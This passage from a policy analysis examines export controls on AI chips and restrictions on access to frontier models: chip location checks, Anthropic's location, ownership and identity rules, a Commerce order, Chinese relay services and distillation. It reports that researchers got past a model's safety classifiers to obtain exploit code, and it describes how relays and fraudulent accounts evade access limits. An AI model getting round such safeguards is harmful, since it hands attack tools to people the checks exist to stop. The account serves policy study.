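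Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough for Singapore but could be too coarse for a data centre near China's border with Vietnam.

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed this test, since a machine that doesn't work can't sign anything. Smugglers could respond by keeping the real chips offline. The missing reply would be ambiguous in the same way as an "unverified" inspection, because honest owners also switch machines off or isolate them from the internet. Still, if 500 chips from one order stopped replying in the same week, an inspector would know where to go first. But the test can't show who is using a chip, so a processor in Singapore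 would pass every time even if a barred company were renting it from Shanghai.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require emerging cloud providers ("neoclouds") outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date. The software estimates a server's location from communication delays and other data about it, and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The requirement applies to companies that openly run data centres, whereas most firms in the criminal cases posed as something else or resold the goods.

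The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

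Nvidia's stronger objection, made publicly in 2025, is that hidden controls in a chip give hackers something to attack. This is a serious worry about a remote off switch, but it applies less to a signed reply, which doesn't need to reveal what the chip is working on or let anyone shut it down.

China raised a similar concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. A year later Beijing objected to the Chip Security Act and two related bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China described the US curbs as a danger to supply chains. If Chinese companies refuse to buy chips with location checks, Nvidia loses lawful sales, but their refusal wouldn't weaken a control on chips they aren't allowed to have anyway. Distrust in other countries would matter more, because lawful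 buyers there might switch to suppliers that don't track their chips.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law but has not passed. On December 3, 2026, Scott agreed to attach it and the two other bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also contains language against remote access to chips.

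Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act may not lead to signed replies from chips, because the draft would accept inspections or company attestations instead, according to Newsroom America. An attestation is a signed promise from the party under suspicion, like an end-use certificate. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee approved in March calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would give owners time to prepare. Rehman also objects that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro allegations support the point about audits. The department could still choose the strictest option, and its choice will probably matter more than whether the bill passes.

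### Did diversion become harder?

The case is strongest for made-to-order chips. Only a few factories can produce them, each factory receives the design, and the rule makes it responsible for physical properties that a front company can't disguise. No newer TSMC dies have been reported in Huawei's processors, which is consistent with this, although an undiscovered supply would also go unreported.

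There is no good evidence that smuggling of Nvidia's chips has fallen. The growing number of prosecutions doesn't show whether it has, and the November 2026 rule is too recent to judge. The price of smuggled chips in China would be a better guide than the number of arrests. If the new controls are working, the mark-up over Nvidia's normal price should rise, because intermediaries will charge more for riskier, slower work. But the mark-up would also rise if Chinese demand grew, and it could fall if the US government allowed more legal sales to China.

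## What limits are placed on who may use frontier AI models?

A company that can't get advanced chips may still be able to use a model that someone else trained on them. Developers of the strongest models mostly decide for themselves whom to serve, and they write the limits into their terms. These limits depend on where a customer is, who owns the company, who the individual user is, what that user has done before, and whether the developer has approved the user for a particular kind of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses all five criteria.

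### Location and ownership

Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries that leaves out China and Russia. OpenAI and Google keep similar lists. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy doesn't mention nationality or citizenship. Under the policy, a Russian living in New Zealand may therefore use Claude, but a visitor to Moscow from New Zealand may not. Besides the IP address, clues to a user's location include the internet provider and the time zone setting, which Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists among the data the company receives automatically.

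A Chinese company could get round a rule based only on location by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies were doing this. From September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations controlled from unsupported regions, including any more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Its main worries were that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve their own models, for instance through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

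The US government issued its ownership rule for export controls, now suspended, later the same month. Anthropic's rule is broader in one way, because the parent company doesn't have to be on any list. But a nominee can hold the shares to get around either rule. When Anthropic verifies an organisation, it asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, all of which a nominee's company has.

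Anthropic's regional rules exclude people located in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees abroad, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. A new usage policy took effect on November 12, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of the regional rules and found them identical.

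Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also contains something close to a ban on straw purchasing. Users may not give others access in breach of the regional rules, let a banned person use their account, or resell or relay Claude without permission. The policy lists penalties from a warning to loss of access. A user who can open another account therefore risks far less than a straw purchaser of guns, who can go to prison.

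OpenAI has begun to require intermediaries that operate openly to do some of the enforcement. Since November 20, 2026, it has reviewed outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, such as routers that send each request to one of several models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), these platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

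### Identity and past conduct

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity, safety and compliance checks. The user photographs a government-issued ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, runs the process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) adds that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check.

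An identity check mainly helps enforce the other limits. It ties an account to a person, so a provider can also ban that person's next account, and it may indicate where they live. The selfie shows only that the document's owner was present during the check.

OpenAI introduced a similar ID check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use its more advanced models through its developer interface. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Like a limit of one handgun a month, this slows an intermediary without stopping him, since each person who lends him an ID can verify only about four organisations a year.

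Account bans exclude people for what they have already done, such as running scams. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Anthropic's bans, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Many of these users had presumably been active for some time. 袁 also reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing attributed 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Like a gun dealer, Anthropic loses sales when it enforces its rules, although 11.4 million bans suggest that it isn't simply ignoring violations.

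### Vetted access

Some limits allow access only to users whom the developer has approved in advance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking tasks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

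Vetting helps because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A bank's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. The bank can show who it is and why it is asking, so the developer can relax the safeguards for the bank without relaxing them for everyone. Users outside Glasswing's partner organisations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI launched a comparable programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Google opened its AI co-scientist to selected research organisations in 2025, though more to test the system than to keep attackers away.

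How quickly a developer must catch an ineligible user depends on what the user wants. A rival company that trains on Claude's answers needs a very large number of them, so closing its accounts after three days may deny it most of the answers it needs. An attacker looking for one serious flaw in one program may find it in an afternoon. Bans therefore work much better against the rival than against the attacker. To stop the attacker, the developer has to refuse access or refuse the request before the harm occurs.

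### The order of June 12, 2026

Three days after releasing its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running.

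The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic thought this was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but other companies can check it because the models Anthropic names include OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

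A nationality rule fit the problem poorly. The weakness was in Fable's safeguards, and an American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one. The order would have let the American keep his access while shutting out a Canadian hospital's security staff. Export law may have been the quickest tool available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option but private, one-off orders like this one.

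### Why did everyone lose access?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said only that the company had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". On June 30, Anthropic explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Mayer Brown also understood the obstacle to be technical, given the short notice.

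That explanation is plausible. Anthropic had been checking documents since April, but only for some users, and it accepted driving licences, which foreign residents can also hold. It described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If, to use invented figures, 100 million of them were foreign and a hurried check wrongly passed one in a thousand, Anthropic would still have given 100,000 people access without the required licence. It would also have needed nationality data from the businesses that build products on its models, because their users may not have Anthropic accounts.

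No nationality check was ready, but with several months' notice Anthropic could probably have kept the models running for Americans who uploaded a passport. The episode therefore doesn't show that such a check is impossible.

Mythos came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption made access depend on a person's employer rather than their nationality, which was much easier to check because Anthropic already knew which organisations used Mythos. Fable, whose users were the general public, remained unavailable.

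Commerce withdrew the whole order on June 30, and access to Fable returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic had satisfied the government by changing what Fable would do for any user, American or foreign. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government early access to test powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company didn't keep its commitments.

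### Is using a model an export?

Commerce had acted through an "is informed" letter, as it does with exporters. Such letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce claimed two sources of authority in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power over items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

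Lawyers doubt that these powers cover AI models at all. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint for a machine. The letter didn't specify which item Claude was necessary for. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's weights, the parameters that someone could copy and take away.

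It is also unclear whether remote use counts as an export. A user in Toronto who sends Claude a question gets text back, but the weights stay on the server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

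The government could make a better argument for controlling particular answers from the model. If Claude writes working attack code for someone abroad, useful technical information has crossed the border even though the weights haven't. That argument wouldn't justify the whole order, which also covered foreigners who wanted help with harmless tasks such as a spreadsheet.

The order's geographical reach is the hardest part to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, while the order applied to people from every country except the United States. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The order's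 withdrawal may have made the case moot, but it also left Commerce free to make the same claim again. The November 2026 rule on rented chips largely avoids the difficulty because its licence requirement applies to hardware.

Even a withdrawn order can change what companies do. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advised AI developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

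### The burden on lawful users

In October 2026, several people with Russian passports said that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after they verified their identity. One was a paying subscriber on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans, and that Anthropic had not commented.

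Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results. Some kept access, while one said he passed a check on October 31 and lost his account after a second check on November 12. A Chinese passport therefore doesn't seem to trigger an automatic ban, though it may count as one warning sign among several. If Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives, its location rule will sometimes work as a nationality rule for people who have moved abroad.

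The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans and won 42,000 of the appeals, so at least 42,000 bans were mistakes by Anthropic's own judgement. If users had appealed every ban and won at the same rate, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than someone who opened a hundred accounts to send spam. But some innocent users will have given up without appealing, and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who carefully hid his location for over a year before Anthropic banned him because its system classified him as under 18.

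Checking only suspicious accounts reduces the number of eligible users who are refused. Suppose 2 percent of a million users are ineligible, and a check catches 90 percent of them but refuses 1 percent of eligible users. If the company checks everyone, it catches 18,000 ineligible users and refuses 9,800 eligible ones. If it checks only 50,000 accounts with warning signs, of which 15,000 are ineligible, it catches 13,500 and wrongly refuses 350. But those 350 will mostly be people who travel often, hold a foreign passport or use a VPN (software that hides their location) for work, and they are likely to be checked again.

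Users who pass the identity check still give up some privacy. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie images, and that Anthropic views them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and doesn't train models on them. Techzine notes that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. If that data leaked, users couldn't replace it the way they would a password. The risk is greatest for people with reason to fear being identified, such as a political exile who uses Claude to write about his government. Techzine also notes that it is unclear what happens to consumers who refuse.

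Other users don't have the right document. Anthropic accepts original physical photo IDs from most countries, but not expired documents, photocopies, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs. A refugee with an expired passport could fail the check, as could someone with only a paper permit while waiting for a new driving licence. If people run out of attempts, Anthropic tells them to contact it through a form. According to EconoTimes, some users said they couldn't change the type of document when Anthropic asked for a second ID, and that the support pages kept redirecting them.

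Limits on what a model will do burden lawful users too. Anthropic admits that the classifier it added in June flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This affects far more people than a document check does, but each of them loses much less. A programmer whose request is flagged gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whereas one of the users banned after showing a Russian passport said he could only download his old chats.

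## How have intermediaries got round limits on AI users?

Anthropic's checks shut out some people who are entitled to use Claude, but people in mainland China, where the company doesn't sell it, can buy access through relay services for about a tenth of the official price. These services are known in China as transfer stations. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, drawing on developers' public discussions, desk research and informal conversations.

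### Suppliers, relays and customers

Qian describes three layers. Suppliers get accounts in bulk, along with the foreign phone numbers and payment methods that sign-up requires. Relay operators pool these accounts, send customers' requests through them and replace the ones Anthropic closes. The customers are programmers, students, professors, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down a relay, its suppliers and customers are still there. Qian thinks a replacement can open within hours.

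Relays are also cheap to start. One operator put the cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700) in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊).

Someone who diverts guns or chips can usually charge more than the retail price, because the end user can't buy them directly. Relay services instead charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. According to Qian, a common rate is one yuan for usage that officially costs a dollar, a discount of about 86 percent.

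A relay can make money at that price only if it pays less for its accounts. Some accounts come with free trial credit or with student or company discounts. Relays also split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, because a subscriber who uses the full allowance gets far more for the money than someone who pays per request. An operator told the magazine that one account had served dozens of people in a day. Other accounts come from stolen payment cards, though Qian says it is hard to verify how many.

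Relays can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. A third source of income may be the customers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through the relay's server, and logs of Claude solving real programming problems would be good material for distillation. Chinese developers say that some relays sell these logs and offer the discount mainly to attract people who will produce them. Qian marks this as unverified, since nobody has shown how common such sales are or who the buyers are. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in the magazine also says that people sell logs to model developers, but doesn't name any of the developers. If AI labs do buy the logs, they can distil Claude without opening fraudulent accounts.

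The discount also attracts people who could buy from the developer directly. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found similar offers in English on underground forums and messaging apps. Some customers are therefore looking for a bargain or for anonymity, so the size of the market overstates how many people use it to get round a limit.

### Fraudulent accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

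Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, though any one of them might seem harmless. It then linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

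Anthropic is highly confident in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them, and it competes with all three labs. The figures may also include activity by other users. Anthropic says one relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If those accounts are among the 24,000, most of the fraudulent accounts belonged to a reseller whose customers included labs. That would support Qian's complaint that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, mistook the relays for something the labs had built for themselves.

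In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using around 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). That is nearly twice the February total, from about the same number of accounts. Evasion may have grown, but the campaigns may have run for different lengths of time, and better detection would also uncover more exchanges.

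### Relay servers

Two very different counts of relay servers reported in September 2026 both come from the security company Team Cymru. According to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026), the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000. The increase doesn't show that the trade grew more than sevenfold, because a longer search also finds servers that were already running. If the later count is cumulative, it may include relays that have since closed.

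Nearly all of the first 10,867 servers ran one of two generations of the same free software, so the scan may have missed relays that work differently. The number of servers is also a poor guide to the number of businesses. One operator can run many, and Qian reports that some programmers have built private relays to keep their data away from the commercial ones.

Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Each address uploaded an average of roughly 440 megabytes a day, far more than one person could type. The uploads could come from automated coding tools or from an office full of people sharing one address.

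Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. Ordinary programming explains the ratio at least as well, because coding tools resend long stretches of code and conversation with each request. A lab that wanted to collect long answers would probably download more relative to its uploads.

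### Fake sign-ups and payments

Okta studied an earlier stage, the opening of accounts. At an AI video company that offers free trials, it counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 IP addresses, or about 420 per address. The logs run from June 2023 to July 2026, so the average was under 3,000 a month. The most common email domain was Chinese, and Okta thinks people in China were very probably getting round regional restrictions. Opportunists elsewhere were also after the free trial.

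These figures are for attempts, and Okta doesn't say how many succeeded. They also come from one company with an attractive free offer, so they can't be scaled up to the whole industry. Okta sells protection against fake sign-ups, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. But it also reports that two English-language resellers accidentally exposed how many customers they had, and each had fewer than 1,000.

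Payments offer another indirect measure. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after US companies released new models. The rise is consistent with customers rushing to try the new models, but Chainalysis can't confirm the cause.

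### What do the customers get?

Some customers who pay for an advanced model get a different one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 relay services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested three popular ones between September and December 2025, comparing eight models on each service, none of them Claude, with the same models bought directly from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

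To identify the model behind a service, the researchers sent it a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In tests on services they had set up themselves, this method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. On the real services, 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model failed. A 3 percent error rate would produce, on average, less than one false alarm across 24 combinations, so most of these failures are probably genuine.

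In the individual results, only six of the 11 resembled a weaker model than the customer had ordered. Four resembled a newer or larger model, and one resembled another version of the same model. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition test, while another small open-weight model scored 3 percent when the researchers ran it directly. Either the services sent only some requests to the small model, or the identification was wrong.

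Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, but only about 37 percent through each of the three relays. The answers from all three relays still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Qian cites the lower scores as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had cut back the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The relays may have bought access from the same supplier, which would explain their nearly identical scores, but the tests can't establish that.

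Price didn't predict how much accuracy a service lost, although with 24 data points the analysis could have detected only a fairly strong relationship. One relay charged the full official price for what appeared to be a substitute for GPT-5. The operators of 15 of the 17 services didn't disclose a verifiable identity, and four of the services had closed by the time the paper was finished. In a separate test of more than 400 relays, described by 中国新闻周刊, nine inserted malicious code into their responses.

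Relay sales overstate access to advanced models because relays sometimes substitute another model for the one they sold. If relays sold a million "Claude" requests but answered 40 percent of them with something else (an invented share), Claude would answer only 600,000. Account counts understate the number of users when people share accounts, since 24,000 accounts with ten people on each would serve 240,000. Substitution doesn't inflate Anthropic's count of exchanges, which includes only requests that reached Claude, but it can inflate estimates based on Team Cymru's traffic figures for the 304 relays.

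### Subsidiaries and staff accounts

The Financial Times reported in July 2026, according to The News International, that large Chinese companies, including the financial group Ant, had used workarounds to access Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some companies reached Claude through their foreign subsidiaries' accounts with Microsoft's cloud service.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly didn't help its staff get Claude but had begun to reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions, according to five employees cited in a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*. This resembles the gun form's example of Mr. Smith giving Mr. Jones the money, since the company pays and an individual's name is on the account. But the engineer also uses the account himself, so his face would match his ID. An identity check would catch him only if it also revealed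 where he was or whom he worked for.

Buying access through a foreign subsidiary breaks Anthropic's rules, but some other AI companies allow it. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales are legal. Chainalysis is therefore wrong to say that the US government bars Chinese companies from tools like Claude and ChatGPT.

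Anthropic's ownership rule may therefore send some Chinese customers to OpenAI and Google instead of keeping them away from advanced AI. It could still deny them something useful if Claude is better for their work. Some apparently thought it was, since they went to the trouble of getting Claude when they could have bought a competitor's model openly.

### People who pass the check for someone else

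Identity checks have created a job that closely resembles straw purchasing. According to Qian, agents recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the checks for accounts that others will use. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it is less certain than her account of prices, which sellers advertise openly.

A black market in verified identities has already formed around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Dealers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a relay supplier pays $30 for a verified identity and thirty customers share the account, the check adds only $1 to the cost of serving each customer.

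The recruits may not understand that criminals could reuse their faces and documents to open bank accounts or commit fraud in their names. Anthropic can close the account, but a recruit who never meant to use it loses little. Many users also never face the check. Qian writes that she uses Claude in mainland China through a VPN and hasn't triggered it.

Relays may find it harder to supply models that require vetted access. In July 2026, one reseller that Okta examined was offering four Claude models, all of them generally available. One reseller is weak evidence, but an organisation that Anthropic has approved also has more to lose by sharing access than someone who opens accounts in bulk. However, Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for education, start-ups and security research, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Someone who gets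 an account by posing as a security researcher might try the same lie to get a restricted model.

### Enforcement by companies

Anthropic has mainly responded by closing accounts. It also blocks payments from Chinese banks and shares technical information about evasion with other labs and cloud companies. But Anthropic says relay networks replace the accounts it bans.

Hale (2026), in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, reports that Alibaba banned the tool after it emerged that it was checking whether people were using it from China. Alibaba considered the check a security risk, but the ban also enforced Anthropic's restriction on Alibaba's own staff, an effect Anthropic may not have planned. Okta says Anthropic planned to remove the check because it had developed other detection methods.

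Companies that carry the traffic can also act against resellers, but don't always. After Okta complained about one reseller, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites, put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site. By mid-July, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address the reseller used.

### Police action in China

The Chinese government has its own concerns about relays. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the Ministry of State Security warned developers on June 8 about leaks of private data, illicit data trading and backdoors. Qian adds that AI services must register with the authorities but most relays don't, and that the smaller ones usually go unpunished.

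In May a relay operator in Shanghai announced that he was closing and that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models. He said he was out on bail, had handed over his proceeds, expected a conviction and couldn't refund his customers. Selling the access to people whom Anthropic excludes was apparently not the offence.

The news frightened other operators, and some closed their relays. One operator told 中国新闻周刊 that his suppliers had begun to demand an internet business licence, which requires a company with at least 1 million yuan in registered capital. He was building a new service with authorised models and expected it to cost more than the unauthorised relays. If most suppliers demanded the licence, far fewer people could run a relay, but suppliers who didn't demand it could undercut the rest.

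### Did access become scarcer or more expensive?

If enforcement had made relaying much harder, prices should have risen, but there is no clear sign that they did. Qian gave a range of 10 to 30 percent of the official price. In June, relays advertised access at 7 percent, and an operator said that some competitors charged as little as 3 percent. In October, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column based on reporting by the news site The Information, put the price at about 10 percent. These figures come from different sellers and may cover different models, so the difference between 3 and 10 percent isn't evidence of a price rise.

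Relays may also have lowered quality instead of raising prices. If a relay that charges 10 percent of the official price starts answering half its requests with a nearly free model, its customers pay 20 percent of the official price for each answer from Claude. Nobody has published repeated tests of the same relays before and after the police action, so the size of any change is unknown.

Resellers were still selling access after the Shanghai arrest. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October, describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. Team Cymru's count of relays also came after the arrest, but there is no comparable earlier count, so the number could have fallen and still been large.

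Account bans can hurt relays and still leave customers with a large discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relay pays $5 for an account and resells its usage at 10 percent of the official price. If Anthropic closes the account after $200 of usage at official prices, the relay collects $20. If Anthropic closes it after $40, the relay collects only $4 and would have to charge 12.5 percent of the official price to break even. Anthropic would have to close each account after only $5 of usage to raise the break-even price to the official one.

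## Which other controls could hold for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

An AI developer, like a company that rents out chips, supplies a service, so it can cut a customer off in the middle of a job. A gun dealer who becomes suspicious a week after a sale can only telephone ATF. The developer can also watch customers every day, while export officials make only rare visits after delivery. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the Chinese lab had released the model it was training on Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

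A developer can withhold only future answers. A lab that has saved ten million of Claude's answers can copy them and train on them for years, whereas diverting a gun supplies only one gun. A single answer may be enough to cause some harms.

### What an account is worth

Someone who supplies accounts to a relay mostly risks only the accounts. Suppose a supplier has a 50 percent chance of losing an account, would lose $20 with it, and spends $5 worth of effort on it (all invented figures). The cost condition then gives

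F > 0.5 × $20 + $5 = $15.

The minimum fee in the first gun example was $250, even though the chance of being caught was only 1 percent. For an AI account, the supplier's minimum fee would rise only to $25 even if detection were certain. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the supplier would have to lose $490 per account for the minimum fee to reach $250. Better detection therefore achieves little by itself while accounts are so cheap. Controls that put something more valuable at risk, such as a company's contract with the developer, should achieve more.

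Customers who share an account also split the $15. But their combined traffic is conspicuous because it arrives at all hours and jumps between unrelated projects. A relay can spread this traffic over thousands of accounts, but those accounts tend to have other things in common. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

### Open-weight substitutes

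A barred user may not need an intermediary for long, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months and nobody can ban a person from a model that runs on his own computer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

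Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also found an average gap of four months in general ability since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

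These gaps limit what any restriction on users can achieve. If an open model matches a restricted one after six months, a perfect restriction delays a barred user by six months. If he finds a relay after two weeks, the actual restriction delays him by two weeks. But a company that competes with the leading developers needs the best model available at any given time, so being six months behind hurts it for as long as the gap lasts.

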